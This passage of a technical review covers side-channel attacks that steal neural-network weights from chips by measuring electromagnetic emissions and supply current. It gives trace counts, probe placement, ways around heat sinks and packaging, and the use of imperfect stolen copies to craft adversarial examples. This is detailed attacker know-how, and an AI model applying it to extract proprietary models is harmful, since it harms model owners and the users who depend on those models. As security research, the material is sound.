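Correlation analysis and template attacks tend to return the right value, a very close neighbour or something far away, whereas Gaussian noise makes every weight slightly wrong. In the attack by Fillo and colleagues, the true weight of 1.43 scored higher than all 1,024 of its nearest neighbours after seven traces. It was harder to distinguish from values such as a half, a quarter or 1/256 of the true weight, because dividing a floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent. When the traces were used in the order they were recorded, the attack kept returning 1/256 of the true value, about 0.0056, until it had used 446 traces.

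The same correlation can therefore describe very different copies. For weights that average zero, a correlation of 0.9994 could mean any of the following:

- every weight has a small error, typically 3.5% of the weights' standard deviation
- one weight in 200, chosen at random, has half its true value
- three weights in 10,000, chosen at random, have the wrong sign

Horváth and colleagues tested only the kind of error in the first line.

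Real errors also come in groups. If all the inputs to a kernel are zero or positive, reversing the sign of every weight in it barely changes the pattern of predicted leakage. Qaiss and colleagues had this problem in the last layer of an eight-layer network, where each of ten kernels calculates the score for one class. Some of their copies consistently misclassified images of one class because all the weights in one kernel had their signs reversed. Such a kernel has 128 of the network's 550,000 weights, so a copy can have 99.98% of its weights exactly right and still fail on a tenth of the images. An attacker with a few labelled images of each class can find this error and reverse it.

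Adding noise to finished weights also leaves out the way an early mistake misleads later searches. Qaiss and colleagues simulated this with 12.24 million traces and a noise level chosen to reproduce the results of *BarraCUDA*. They ran the attack under two sets of conditions:

| Conditions | First-layer weights exactly right | Second-layer weights exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights and inputs, true earlier values supplied | 85.76% | 76.39% |
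| Trained weights, realistic inputs, attacker relies on own earlier results | 33.9% | 1.74% |

The weights and inputs changed along with the help, so the spread of errors may not explain the whole difference. The lower row is still much closer to what a real attacker would face. An attacker who got 1.74% of the second layer right would have little correct information to use in attacking the third.

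### Whole models rebuilt from leakage

A copied network can match the original's accuracy without matching all of its weights. In simulations with no noise, Qaiss and colleagues could not recover every weight of their eight-layer network even with 150,000 traces, but 5,000 traces were enough for a copy that matched the original's classification accuracy of 84.45%. For VGG-11, which has 11 layers, the copy took 20,000 traces to reach the original's 92.78%. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers to extract, 200,000 traces were not enough, and the computation for that attempt would have cost more than $5,000 at commercial rates.

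Weights in deeper layers are harder to recover because the values that reach those layers vary less from one image to the next, so different candidate weights predict nearly the same signal. The 2024 review gives a different reason for the effect of depth. Some inputs are always zero, which makes the weights they multiply impossible to recover. Those weights don't affect the result, so the recovered VGG-11 matched the original's accuracy even though many weights in one of its last layers were wrong.

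Two models with the same classification accuracy can give different answers. If each is right on 90% of images, they could agree on all of them or disagree on as many as 20%. A copy's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the original. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) measures fidelity after an attack that used electromagnetic traces from a microcontroller.

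They used the traces to tell whether a neuron's ReLU was on (its input was positive) or off, rather than to read the weights directly. They started with one network input that switched the neuron on and another that switched it off, then repeatedly halved the gap by testing the midpoint until they found a point very close to the boundary. At the boundary, the neuron's weighted sum, including the bias, is zero, so each point gives one equation for the weights and bias.

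Enough boundary points determine a neuron's weights and bias up to a common factor. If the factor is positive, its size does not matter, because doubling the weights and bias only doubles the neuron's output, and halving the next layer's weights for that output cancels the change. The goal of the attack is therefore a network that behaves like the original, even if its individual weights differ. After extracting each layer in this way, Coqueret and colleagues trained the final layer to reproduce the original network's answers.

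The copy of a shortened MobileNet agreed with the original on 88.4% of inputs, and the copy of a fully connected network with 1.7 million parameters agreed on 93.2%. This is much stronger evidence of a stolen model than a rank of 0 for a few weights, but the networks ran on a microcontroller. On a GPU or a large array, many neurons are active at once, so isolating the state of one would be harder. Qaiss and colleagues used only simulated traces, so neither study demonstrates the theft of a whole model from an accelerator.

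### What an imperfect copy is good for

An attacker who wants to fool the original model may not need a high-fidelity copy. Coqueret and colleagues used their two copies to create adversarial examples, and 95.8% and 96.7% of these also fooled the original. An exact copy would have done only slightly better. In noise-free simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, the copy made from 5,000 traces worked as well for creating adversarial examples as the original model, and better than a substitute trained from scratch.

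A partial copy can also reduce the number of labelled images an attacker needs for training. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered, reset the others and trained the network. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer images they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. An attacker can tell roughly where to stop extracting, because when the extraction of a layer fails, the best candidate's correlation no longer stands out from the rest.

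These savings depend on starting with several good layers, which were recovered from simulated traces without noise. The retraining also used CIFAR-10, the dataset the original networks were trained on. Someone who steals a model because they lack suitable training data would benefit less.

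## How much do the chip package and heat sink hide?

A chip's package weakens the signal mainly by keeping the probe away from the die. Plastic hardly absorbs magnetic fields at the frequencies these attacks use, so removing it helps mainly by letting the probe get a few tenths of a millimetre closer. Near a small circuit, that distance can change the SNR by a factor of more than 100. Metal lids and heat sinks block the field directly, but a powerful chip overheats without them.

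### What lies between the die and the probe

In a wire-bonded package, the die lies face up under plastic, and thin bond wires connect its edges to the package's pins. *Strengths and Limitations of High-Resolution Electromagnetic Field Measurements for Side-Channel Analysis* (Heyszl, Merli and colleagues, 2012) gives the thickness of the plastic above the die as roughly 0.3 millimetres. The bond wires carry the supply current through much larger loops than the wiring on the die, so outside the package their field can mask the fields of individual circuits. Heyszl and colleagues suggest that this happened in an earlier study, where leaks measured outside the package did not match the positions of the leaking circuits. Bond wires can also undermine a defence. *Blindsight* (2018) describes an encryption chip with a built-in voltage regulator that was supposed to hide its emissions, but the wires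 to the encryption circuit still emitted a signal when the regulator was running.

In a flip-chip package, the die sits face down and small solder bumps connect it to the package. Even where the back of the silicon is bare, as on the Jetson Orin Nano, the transistors and their wiring are under silicon that is usually several tenths of a millimetre thick.

Many desktop and server processors have a metal lid over the die, and most powerful chips carry a heat sink. A changing magnetic field drives currents in metal, and these currents produce an opposing field. The field inside the metal shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 over each skin depth δ:

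δ = √( ρ / (π · f · μ) )

Here ρ is the metal's resistivity, μ its magnetic permeability and f the frequency. In copper, the skin depth is about 65 micrometres at 1 MHz and 2 micrometres at 1 GHz, so almost nothing passes through a lid one millimetre thick. Any signal outside has to come around the lid, through gaps at its edges or from currents in the pins and circuit board.

*ShieldBypass* (2026) reports that electromagnetic shielding suppressed the signal that a passive probe could pick up. However, an attacker could still distinguish coarse differences in what the device was executing by sending a radio signal at it and measuring the reflection, because the chip's impedance varies with its activity. This result doesn't show that an attacker could recover weights the same way.

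Distance also blurs spatial detail. Above a flat layer of currents, a field pattern that repeats every L millimetres fades with height z as e^(−2πz/L). At a height of 0.3 millimetres, a pattern that repeats every 4 millimetres keeps 62% of its strength, but one that repeats every half millimetre keeps 2%. A probe outside the package may therefore show which side of a chip is active but not which of two neighbouring circuits is. At these distances, plastic and air weaken all signal frequencies about equally, while metal weakens high frequencies more.

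### What a few millimetres cost

A circuit's current flows in loops. On the axis of a circular loop of radius a that carries a current I, the magnetic field at distance r is

B = μ₀ · I · a² / ( 2 · (a² + r²)^(3/2) )

where μ₀ is a constant. When r is much larger than a, the field falls as 1/r³, so doubling the distance cuts its amplitude by a factor of eight. The SNR depends on the square of the amplitude, so it falls by a factor of 64 if the noise stays the same.

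Noise from the receiver, meaning the amplifier and the oscilloscope, stays the same as the probe moves away from the chip. But on a busy accelerator, much of the noise comes from other circuits on the same die, and their fields also weaken with distance. Suppose the SNR is 0.01 at a distance of 1 millimetre, and all the circuits are small and equally far from the probe. The table compares a measurement in which the receiver produces all the noise with one in which other circuits produce 99% of it. The trace counts assume a perfect leakage model.

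| Distance | SNR, all noise from receiver | Traces needed | SNR, 99% of noise from chip | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 0.01 | 2,800 | 0.01 | 2,800 |
| 2 mm | 0.00016 | 177,000 | 0.0061 | 4,500 |
| 4 mm | 0.0000024 | 11.3 million | 0.00024 | 116,000 |

Moving the probe from 1 to 2 millimetres away loses the attacker little, because the chip's own noise fades along with the signal. By 4 millimetres, the chip's noise is well below the receiver's, and each further doubling of the distance cuts the signal-to-noise ratio by the full factor of 64.

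The example understates the attacker's difficulty in one respect, because other circuits are not usually the same distance from the probe as the target. A probe 0.1 millimetres above its target is ten times closer to it than to a circuit 1 millimetre to the side. By the 1/r³ rule, it picks up the target about 1,000 times more strongly than the other circuit. At a height of 1 millimetre, it picks up the target only 2.8 times more strongly. An attacker who has to stay outside the package therefore receives a weaker signal, and a larger share of it comes from other circuits.

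### One chip at two distances

Heyszl and colleagues measured the effect of distance on a wire-bonded FPGA. They dissolved the plastic with fuming nitric acid and configured two small circuits that repeatedly applied a step of the AES cipher to an 8-bit value. One circuit ran through 87 values before it started again and the other through 81. Averaging the recording over each of these intervals separated the two circuits' signals from each other and from the noise. Converted from decibels, the best SNR for each type of measurement was:

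| Measurement | Best SNR |
|---|---|
| Probe about 0.05 mm above the front of the die | 3.0 |
| Same probe, raised by 0.3 mm | 0.022 |
| Probe touching the back of the die | about 0.09 |
| Supply current, through a resistor | 1.2 |

Raising the probe by about the thickness of the missing plastic reduced the SNR by a factor of 130. If the noise stayed the same, the signal's amplitude fell by a factor of 11.5. For a loop with a radius of 0.15 millimetres, roughly the size of the test circuits, the full formula predicts a factor of 14 for a move from 0.05 to 0.35 millimetres. The 1/r³ rule would predict 343, but it does not apply so close to the source.

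The plastic had been removed in both cases, so this was not strictly a comparison between an intact chip and an opened one. Replacing plastic with air should make little difference to a magnetic field. The chip was also not running a neural network, but its registers leaked according to the Hamming distance between successive values, as the registers that hold partial sums do. The fields from both kinds of register weaken with distance in the same way.

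The factor of 130 transfers less well. At an SNR of 3, the signal is already stronger than the noise, so raising the probe would require only about 34 times as many traces. Attacks on accelerators start with an SNR far below 1, so they would need nearly 130 times as many if receiver noise dominated. If noise from the chip's other multipliers dominated, the increase would depend on how much selectivity the probe lost.

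A bare flip-chip accelerator exposes the back of its die, so an attacker can reach the silicon without using acid to remove the package. However, the SNR measured at the back was about 32 times lower than at the front, even with the probe touching the silicon. Heyszl and colleagues think the silicon itself and the greater distance to the upper metal layers, which carry the useful signals, may explain the loss.

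### Why the power signal is smoother

With the probe raised, a simple measurement of the supply current gave a far better SNR than the probe. The current reaches the attacker through wires, so the thickness of the plastic doesn't affect it, although the supply network smooths it along the way.

Designers place decoupling capacitors on the die, in the package and on the board. When thousands of transistors switch at once, the nearest capacitors provide the burst of charge and then refill more slowly from the supply. This smooths the current drawn from the supply. If the supply path has resistance R and the capacitors have capacitance C, variations in that current are weakened above a frequency of about 1/(2πRC). With 0.1 ohms and 1 microfarad, the threshold is 1.6 MHz, and a variation at 500 MHz shrinks about 300-fold. Real capacitors also have inductance, which makes them less effective at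 very high frequencies.

The smoothing spreads each clock cycle's signal into the next. Close to the die, Heyszl and colleagues found leakage only in the first 10 nanoseconds of a 50-nanosecond cycle, at frequencies from 100 MHz to 1.5 GHz. In the supply current, the leakage lasted almost the whole cycle and overlapped with that of neighbouring cycles. The supply current's highest correlation with the predicted bit flips was 0.094, compared with 0.234 for the probe near the die. By the standard estimate, an attack would therefore need about 3,100 traces instead of 490. The smoothing did help an attacker in one way, because a longer signal is less sensitive to badly aligned traces.

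The field around the supply's bond wires showed the same overlap between cycles. A probe outside a closed wire-bonded package may therefore record something close to the smoothed supply current, even though it measures the electromagnetic field.

### The opened microcontroller in CSI NN

The first attacks to recover a neural network's weights in this way used an opened package. In 2018, Batina and colleagues mainly targeted the ATmega328P, an 8-bit microcontroller they chose partly because it gives clean measurements. They opened its package mechanically, held a small commercial near-field probe over the die and used signals from the chip to mark the start and end of each computation.

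The chip carried out one operation at a time, so the team could count the neurons in a trace by eye. They identified each activation function by how long it took. ReLU took about 6 microseconds, and softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, took about 814. Tanh and sigmoid had similar averages of 185 and 189 microseconds, but their fastest runs took 52 and 152 microseconds. To find the boundaries between layers, the team tested whether a neuron's multiplications correlated with the network's known inputs, which should happen only in the first layer.

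The chip stored each 32-bit weight as four separate bytes, so correlation analysis could search for one byte at a time. In *SCA Strikes Back*, a later account of the work, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues put the number of traces needed at about 200 per weight. The team accepted errors of up to 0.01. In one case the attack returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89.

They then attacked an ARM Cortex-M3, a 32-bit microcontroller running at 84 MHz, where the measurements were noisier and the attack needed about twice as many traces. They describe opening the package only for the 8-bit chip, so the difference does not clearly show the effect of packaging. On the Cortex-M3 they copied a network with four hidden layers, and the copy classified with 60.87% accuracy, compared with 60.90% for the original. A copied convolutional network reached 78.11%, compared with 78.47% for its original. In 2019 the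 team also reported copying a larger network that recognised handwritten digits, with an average weight error of 0.0025 and a loss of 0.01 percentage points in accuracy.

Batina and colleagues give no results for the 8-bit chip with its package closed. Even if closing it had multiplied the number of traces needed by 100, the attack would probably have remained practical. The team could record 200 traces in less than a minute, so 20,000 would have taken less than two hours. The same factor would turn the ten days of recording for the Jetson Nano GPU into almost three years, so a package gives the most protection to chips that are already hard to measure.

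### The Neural Compute Stick 2

*Side-Channel Attacks against Neural Network Hardware Accelerators* (Treff, 2021) studied a consumer product, Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, which is a USB stick containing a low-power chip for running neural networks. Treff removed the casing to bring an electromagnetic probe close to the board. *Extracting Machine Learning Models from IoT ML Accelerators* (Treff, Tiemann and colleagues, 2021), a poster on the same project, describes removing the stick's shielding. The stick could stay closed for the power measurement because Treff soldered a 1.1-ohm resistor into a USB extension cable and measured there.

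The sequence of layers was visible in both signals from a single run, recorded with an oscilloscope that cost less than $500. The network had two convolutional layers, each followed by a pooling layer (which shrinks the image), and two fully connected layers. Treff matched each peak to its layer by loading successively longer parts of the network. The last layer was so small that it hardly showed, and convolutional and fully connected layers looked alike because the chip runs both as convolutions.

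Treff could not recover any weights from either signal and, citing a lack of time, did not determine why. The oscilloscope may have contributed, since its bandwidth was 30 MHz and the leakage that Heyszl and colleagues found near their circuits began at about 100 MHz. The thesis does not compare measurements with and without the stick's cover, so it is unclear whether the shielding would have hidden the layers from the probe. An attacker with access to the cable would hardly need these measurements. Treff copied the whole model by reading the USB traffic while the computer loaded the network onto the stick, and the copy disagreed with the original on one of 70,000 images.

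### When the heat sink has to stay on

A more powerful chip is harder to expose because it needs constant cooling. Horvath and colleagues warn in *Kraken* that removing the heat sink from a consumer GPU such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 can easily damage it unless the attacker has suitable cooling equipment. Even with such equipment, the GPU may overheat and shut down during the attack, and a probe over the die is easy to notice.

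At the card's rated power of 450 watts, the die would go from 40°C to 100°C in roughly a tenth of a second if no heat escaped. The die is about 2.5 centimetres across. If it is 0.8 millimetres thick, it contains about half a cubic centimetre of silicon, which takes about 0.8 joules to warm by one degree. Jetson boards use a few watts to a few tens of watts, so they are much easier to cool while leaving room for a probe.

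An attacker who removes the heat sink could keep the GPU from overheating by running it in short bursts, lowering its clock speed or building a liquid cooler with a gap for the probe. Pausing for one second after each run would add three and a half days to a recording of 300,000 traces, the average that one of the attacks in *Kraken* needed on the much smaller Orin Nano. Lowering the clock speed requires control over the victim's machine. The attacker could instead leave the heat sink in place and measure elsewhere, such as at the capacitors beside the chip or with an antenna further away.

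### Several dies in one package

Large AI accelerators often have stacks of memory beside the processor die, and some chips consist of several smaller dies, called chiplets. In many phones, a memory package sits directly on top of the processor and keeps a near-field probe away from it. An attacker outside such a package faces more distance and more sources of noise, but the plastic and lid don't obstruct an attacker who controls one of the dies inside.

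In *Spying Across Chiplets*, Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues (2026) simulated this second case for a small AES circuit. The spying chiplet, a type that normally handles wireless communication, faced the victim across a 20-micrometre air gap. A metal plate 50 micrometres wide picked up the electric field of the victim's supply line. This coupling passed on only changes in the current, so the researchers added up the samples to recover the current's original shape. They identified the secret byte from 256 traces, one for each possible input. With a 1-millimetre wire instead of the plate, the attack worked only on the last part of each trace, where the circuit's output changed.

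A neural network accelerator would be much noisier than the simulated victim. The simulation also favoured the attacker by simplifying the materials and supply wiring and leaving out the decoupling capacitors that a real chip might have on that line. The researchers conclude only that some signal can cross the gap, and advise caution about how strong and clean it would be.

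## How much depends on where the probe is placed?

A small probe close to the die can pick up a circuit's signal clearly at one point but not at another less than a millimetre away. When Heyszl and colleagues held their probe above one of the two test circuits on their FPGA, that circuit's predicted bit flips correlated strongly with the signal. The other circuit, about 0.9 millimetres away, showed no significant correlation. Position matters less beside the capacitors of a chip's power supply, where the signals of many circuits mix. *BarraCUDA* recovered parameters from two Nvidia boards using measurements at such capacitors.

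### What a coil picks up

A magnetic near-field probe is a tiny coil. If the field through it oscillates at frequency f with amplitude B, the amplitude of the induced voltage is

V = 2π · f · N · A · B

where N is the number of turns and A is the coil's area. Only the part of the field that passes straight through the coil counts towards B.

A coil 0.5 millimetres wide has 25 times the area of one 0.1 millimetres wide, so in a uniform field it produces 25 times the voltage. *Electromagnetic Side-Channel Analysis of PRESENT Lightweight Cipher* (2025), a study of an Arduino board, found that the voltage increased with the probe's diameter. A wide coil helps when the receiver's noise is the main problem, but it adds up the fields of everything beneath it, so a narrow coil is better at separating neighbouring circuits. *Side-channel analysis*, a product page from the probe maker Langer EMV, lists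 a resolution of 0.06 millimetres for its smallest coil, which is 0.1 millimetres wide, and 0.3 millimetres for a coil 0.5 millimetres wide.

A more selective probe is not always better. *EM-X-DL* (2020) compared probes on an 8-bit microcontroller running the AES cipher in software. The more selective probe measured less leakage, even at its best position, because software spreads the leak over much of the chip and there is no single register to aim at. An attacker has more reason to use a narrow coil on an accelerator, where hundreds of multipliers may be working beside the one that handles the target weight.

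A coil lying flat above the chip measures the vertical part of the magnetic field, and an upright coil measures the horizontal part. The field of a straight wire circles the wire, so directly above the wire it is horizontal and a flat coil picks up nothing. A flat coil at height h above the wire picks up the strongest signal at a horizontal distance h to either side. An upright coil with its plane parallel to the wire picks up the strongest signal directly above it. Scans of the same chip with different coil orientations can therefore give different best positions.

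Heyszl and colleagues used a flat coil to measure the SNR of 3.0 near the front of the die. With an upright coil of the same width, the best SNR was 0.13, about 23 times lower, although the leaking regions were more compact. When they turned the upright coil by 90 degrees, the SNR fell further and the regions spread out. An electric-field probe detected no signal.

Heyszl and colleagues found that leakage near the power supply was mainly below 200 MHz, so they suggest filtering out everything below that frequency to concentrate on local signals. A probe whose upper frequency limit is too low would record mostly signals from the supply.

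A picture of the chip's layout is only a rough guide to where to place the probe. Bae, Park and colleagues report in *ProbeShooter* that a die's strongest emissions come from the top metal layers, whose thick wires distribute power, rather than directly from the logic underneath. They also note that the map of leaking spots can change with the coil's diameter, orientation and height, even on the same chip.

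### Searching for a leaking spot

To find a good position, attackers usually move the probe across a grid and run a leakage test at each point. For *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues loaded a network with the target's architecture onto the board and looked for the locations where the test gave the strongest result for a weight, and for those where the signal correlated most strongly with random values of the weight. In a 2024 conference talk, they showed a scan of the Jetson Nano's chip that used steps of 0.3 millimetres.

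Such a scan can require more traces than the attack. A square with 10-millimetre sides has about 1,150 positions at that spacing, and halving the spacing would quadruple the number. In *BarraCUDA*, 30,000 traces were enough to show that a weight leaked at a good position. Recording that many at every position would take about 35 million traces, compared with at most 20 million for the attack.

Coarse leaks are easier to find. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues scanned the whole chip of a Jetson Nano and found several locations that revealed the network's architecture. They had slowed the GPU to 76 MHz, about a twelfth of its maximum speed.

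Attackers can also avoid testing every point. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues used their infrared image of the die to limit the search to the area around the GPU's arithmetic units. In *Swarm in EM Hay*, Mehta, Nouraniboosjin and colleagues (2025) automated the search with particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of trial positions towards the best ones found so far. On a microcontroller and an FPGA running AES, this method found strong leaks faster than a grid scan and reduced the number of traces needed to recover the key by up to a factor of 16. By the standard estimate, a 16-fold reduction corresponds to a correlation about four times higher.

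Bae and colleagues choose the probe position without a leakage test. They run a short loop on a processor core, which makes the strength of the emissions rise and fall at a regular rate. This variation appears in the spectrum of the emissions as extra peaks on both sides of the clock frequency. For example, a loop that takes seven clock cycles on a 700 MHz core repeats 100 million times a second, so there are peaks at 600 and 800 MHz. The best position for the probe is where these peaks are strongest. Measuring a spectrum at each point is much faster than collecting thousands of traces for a leakage test.

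A second version of the method works on a chip whose software the attacker cannot control. The attacker feeds a weak signal into the core's power supply, where it mixes with the clock. In one test, a 500 kHz signal and a 24 MHz clock produced a peak at 24.5 MHz. Bae and colleagues tested both versions on processor cores, including those of a Raspberry Pi 4, but not on a GPU or another neural network accelerator. The method finds the supply wires of a whole core, so an attacker could not use it to find where a particular weight leaks best.

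### Why one position may not suit every weight

Each weight leaks where the chip processes it. The areas where the two FPGA circuits gave significant correlations did not overlap. Heyszl and colleagues expected the areas to remain separate even if the circuits were side by side, with their centres 0.25 millimetres apart, but not if the logic of the two circuits was interleaved. In earlier work on cryptographic chips, *Localized electromagnetic analysis of cryptographic implementations* (2012), Heyszl, Mangard and colleagues used differences in distance from the probe to tell which register was active.

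The processing elements of a systolic array are in different places and hold different weights, so the best probe position for one weight may be a poor one for a weight on the other side of the array. According to Brosch and colleagues, an attacker who faces several weights at once can either include all of them in the leakage model or measure single elements with a local probe. Local probing keeps the number of candidates small but requires new recordings whenever the probe moves. If one position covered 16 neighbouring elements, a 64×64 array would need 256 sets of recordings.

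On a GPU, the same arithmetic unit processes many weights in turn, so a probe position that works for one weight of a kernel may work for the others. But a large GPU divides its work among many streaming multiprocessors, which are blocks of arithmetic units with their own schedulers and registers. The Jetson Nano has one and the Jetson Orin Nano has eight. For desktop and data-centre GPUs, Horvath and colleagues suggest locating and scanning every multiprocessor, using several probes in parallel if the network is large enough to occupy all the multiprocessors.

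### BarraCUDA on two Jetson boards

Horvath and colleagues published *BarraCUDA* at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. They knew of no earlier attack that had recovered a network's parameters from a GPU through physical measurements. They assume that the attacker has the victim's board, knows the network's architecture and owns an identical board for profiling.

On the profiling device, the team first worked out the order in which the GPU's code added the products. The code came from TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running trained networks, whose source code is not public, so they converted the compiled program into readable instructions. They then used the leakage test to find where in the trace each weight leaked. After that, correlation analysis could recover the weights from recordings of the target network, a version of the image classifier EfficientNet-B0.

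The team removed the heat sinks from both boards, cooled the chips with an external fan and ran the GPUs at their highest supported clock speeds. On the Jetson Nano, they found several leaking spots on the chip's surface and another between two capacitors in the power-supply circuit. They could extract parameters from both the best spot on the chip and the one between the capacitors, but used the second for the rest of the work because placing the probe there was easier and did not require a detailed scan.

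On the Jetson Orin Nano, the same probe worked between three nearby capacitors but not on the chip's surface. On the surface, only a second, higher-frequency probe picked up exploitable signals. The first probe covers 1 MHz to 1 GHz and the second covers 30 MHz to 3 GHz. Both ranges include the Orin's clock frequency of 625 MHz, but only the second includes 1.25 GHz, twice the clock frequency, where a clocked circuit also emits.

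The frequency range may not be the whole explanation, because the first probe worked on the surface of the Nano, whose clock is faster, and the two probes are also built differently.

The main results all came from the first probe, held between capacitors:

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency | 920 MHz | 625 MHz |
| Weight format | FP16 | INT8 |
| Layers attacked | First two convolutional layers | First convolutional layer |
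| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Traces needed per parameter | At most 20 million | At most 3 million, about 300,000 on average |
| Recording time | 10 days | 1 day |
| Alignment time | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The attacker reuses one set of traces for every parameter, so the computing time grows with the number of parameters but the recording time does not. At six minutes each, 9,564 parameters would take about 40 days on one graphics card, although an attacker could divide the work among many cards.

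The table does not show that the Orin Nano leaks more than the Nano, because the attack on the Orin had only 256 candidates for each weight, used a different GPU instruction and covered only one layer. It also left out the biases, which the Orin's software stored as 32-bit numbers and which therefore had too many possible values to test. When the Orin processed 16 images at once instead of one, the team recovered a weight from 500,000 traces, which took five days to record and align.

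Both attacks needed at least about 5 billion samples per second. Even a slow chip can require fast sampling. On the FPGA that Heyszl and colleagues measured, the clock ran at only 20 MHz, but the correlation peaks lasted less than a nanosecond, so they estimated that an attacker would need about 2 billion samples per second.

Capacitors are practical places to measure because an attacker can see them and find the same one on any board of the same model. But Bae and colleagues point out that measurements at a capacitor resemble power measurements and lose the main benefit of a local probe, which is to exclude other parts of the chip. *BarraCUDA* does not report whether the capacitor positions still work with the heat sinks in place.

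Measuring over the die might greatly reduce the number of traces an attack needs. In the later *Kraken* attack, Horvath and colleagues held the higher-frequency probe over the Orin Nano's arithmetic units and needed roughly 10,000 traces to recover a weight, compared with an average of 300,000 in *BarraCUDA*. They also changed the leakage model, the clock frequency and the type of arithmetic unit they attacked, so the improvement can't be attributed to probe position alone.

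Nvidia acknowledged the findings of *BarraCUDA* and recommended that users prevent physical access to their devices.

### Returning the probe to the same place

An attacker cannot run the usual search for a probe position on the victim's device, because the leakage test requires changing the weights. They have to find a good position on the profiling device and then place the probe at the same point on the victim's.

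How precisely the probe must be placed depends on the attack. Correlation analysis needs a position where the probe picks up leakage, but it doesn't have to match an earlier measurement exactly. A template attack needs the victim's traces to resemble those from the profiling device. A small shift of the probe can change the signal's shape enough that the templates fit poorly, even if the new position leaks just as much.

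The simplest way to reposition a probe is to line it up with visible features under a microscope. This is imprecise, and a metal shield or the bare back of a die may have no such features. Another method is to scan the victim's chip for the point where the traces best match the earlier ones, but this is slow.

In *Automated Probe Repositioning for On-Die EM Measurements*, Richter, Wild and Moradi (2019) trained a neural network to estimate the probe's position from the traces. They opened the package of a small microcontroller and recorded 200 traces at each of 5,000 random positions, using a coil 0.15 millimetres wide. An attacker could then measure a few points on a second chip, use the network to find where the same signals occurred on the first, and calculate how much the two setups differ.

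The average error was 0.044 millimetres when the microcontroller ran AES in software and 0.051 millimetres when it used its built-in AES circuit. Both are about a third of the coil's width. The estimates were better above the logic and worse near the edge of the scanned area, where the power lines carry current for a larger part of the chip and the signal depends less on position. Richter and colleagues trained and tested on the same chip, so differences between chips could make the errors larger.

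In *ProbeNav*, Probst, Wiesent and colleagues (2025) needed only one trace per position and cut the total number of traces for repositioning by a factor of 28 compared with earlier work. They, too, tested the method on a microcontroller.

### What a misplaced probe costs

A simple model shows why a close probe is sensitive to small errors. Suppose the target is a very small horizontal loop of current, and a tiny flat coil is at height h above it and a distance d to the side. The coil's signal is proportional to

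(2h² − d²) / (h² + d²)^(5/2)

The table gives the increase in the number of traces compared with a centred coil at the same height. It assumes a low SNR and noise that does not change with position.

| Sideways error | Coil 0.3 mm above the target | Coil 1 mm above the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 1.9 times as many | 1.1 times as many |
| 0.2 mm | 10 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.3 mm | 130 times | 1.7 times |
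| 0.5 mm | 5,100 times | 4 times |

The lower coil is still the better choice if the attacker can place it well, because its SNR is about 1,400 times higher when there is no placement error. With an error of half a millimetre, the two coils perform about equally well. With an error of 0.42 millimetres, the lower coil would pick up nothing, because the field there runs parallel to it. Real coils and circuits are wide enough to blur this blind spot, and on a real chip the noise from other circuits also changes as the probe moves.

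Measurements of this effect are rare. The most detailed are in *Profiling Resilient to Change in Probe Position* (Bursztein, Gruber and colleagues, 2026), which studied AES on microcontrollers in closed packages. Laboratories in Munich and Zurich each measured a chip of the same model at 121 points, 0.5 millimetres apart, with a coil 0.25 millimetres wide. The Zurich team positioned its probe by eye from a photo.

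The researchers trained neural networks to recover a secret byte and recorded the average rank of the true value among the 256 candidates, where random guessing gives 127.5. They counted a grid point as leaking if a network trained on measurements from it had an average rank of 120 or lower. About 20% of the points leaked with the probe less than 0.2 millimetres from the package, and about 12% did with the probe a quarter of a millimetre higher. Most positions were therefore of little use, even though the grid was centred on a spot that the researchers already knew to leak.

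Bursztein and colleagues also trained a network on 7.9 million traces from the best position alone. On the same chip, it did better at that position than a network trained on traces from many positions. It did worse at every other point on the grid, so placing the probe half a millimetre off was enough to remove its advantage. On the other laboratory's chip, it detected significant leakage at only one point. The network trained on many positions detected leakage over a wider area, even though it was trained on only about a fifth as many traces.

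An attacker can therefore make up for imprecise positioning by profiling at several nearby points. This might also help against an accelerator, but the experiment used software AES running at 10 MHz. On a chip where many multipliers run in parallel, moving the probe changes the mixture of signals as well as their strength.

No study of a neural network accelerator appears to have measured how the number of traces needed, or the share of weights recovered, changes as the probe moves away from its best position. *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken* report results only for positions the researchers chose for their strong leakage, so it is unclear how many more traces an attacker would need with the probe a few tenths of a millimetre away.

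## How do noise, timing jitter and parallel computation raise the number of traces?

Even at the best probe position, a trace contains much more than the leak from one weight. An attacker can usually overcome random noise by recording more traces. Jitter, the variation in when an operation occurs, takes more traces to overcome because it moves the leak to a different place in each trace. Parallel computation can expose a weight if all the units use it, because an attacker can then predict their combined signal. But if the units multiply the same input by different weights, the combined signal can mislead the attacker no matter how many traces they record.

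### Which noise averaging removes

Averaging runs with the same input reduces random noise but not the power used by the chip's other multiplications, which Brosch and colleagues treat as a separate kind of noise. A chip in a real product may also run an operating system, whose activity is mostly not synchronized with the network and so behaves much like random noise.

| Disturbance | Averaging runs with the same input | Recording more inputs | Other remedies |
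|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from the amplifier and oscilloscope | Reduces it | Reduces its effect | Better equipment, a closer probe |
| Unrelated activity, such as an operating system | Reduces it, unless it keeps step with the network | Reduces its effect | Filters, a local probe |
| Multiplications of other, independent inputs | No effect | Reduces its effect | A local probe, a fuller leakage model |
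| Multiplications of the same input by other weights | No effect | Can leave a false signal | A local probe, profiling |
| Jitter | Blurs the leak | Leaves the leak spread out | Alignment, adding up neighbouring cycles |

Too much averaging wastes recordings. Suppose the signal from the target register has a variance of 1, fifteen similar registers add a variance of 15, and the instruments add 985. The SNR is then 0.001. The standard estimate gives these figures for an attacker who averages several runs for each input:

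| Runs averaged per input | Different inputs needed | Total recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27,700 | 27,700 |
| 10 | 3,150 | 31,500 |
| 100 | 700 | 70,000 |
| 10,000 | 430 | 4.3 million |

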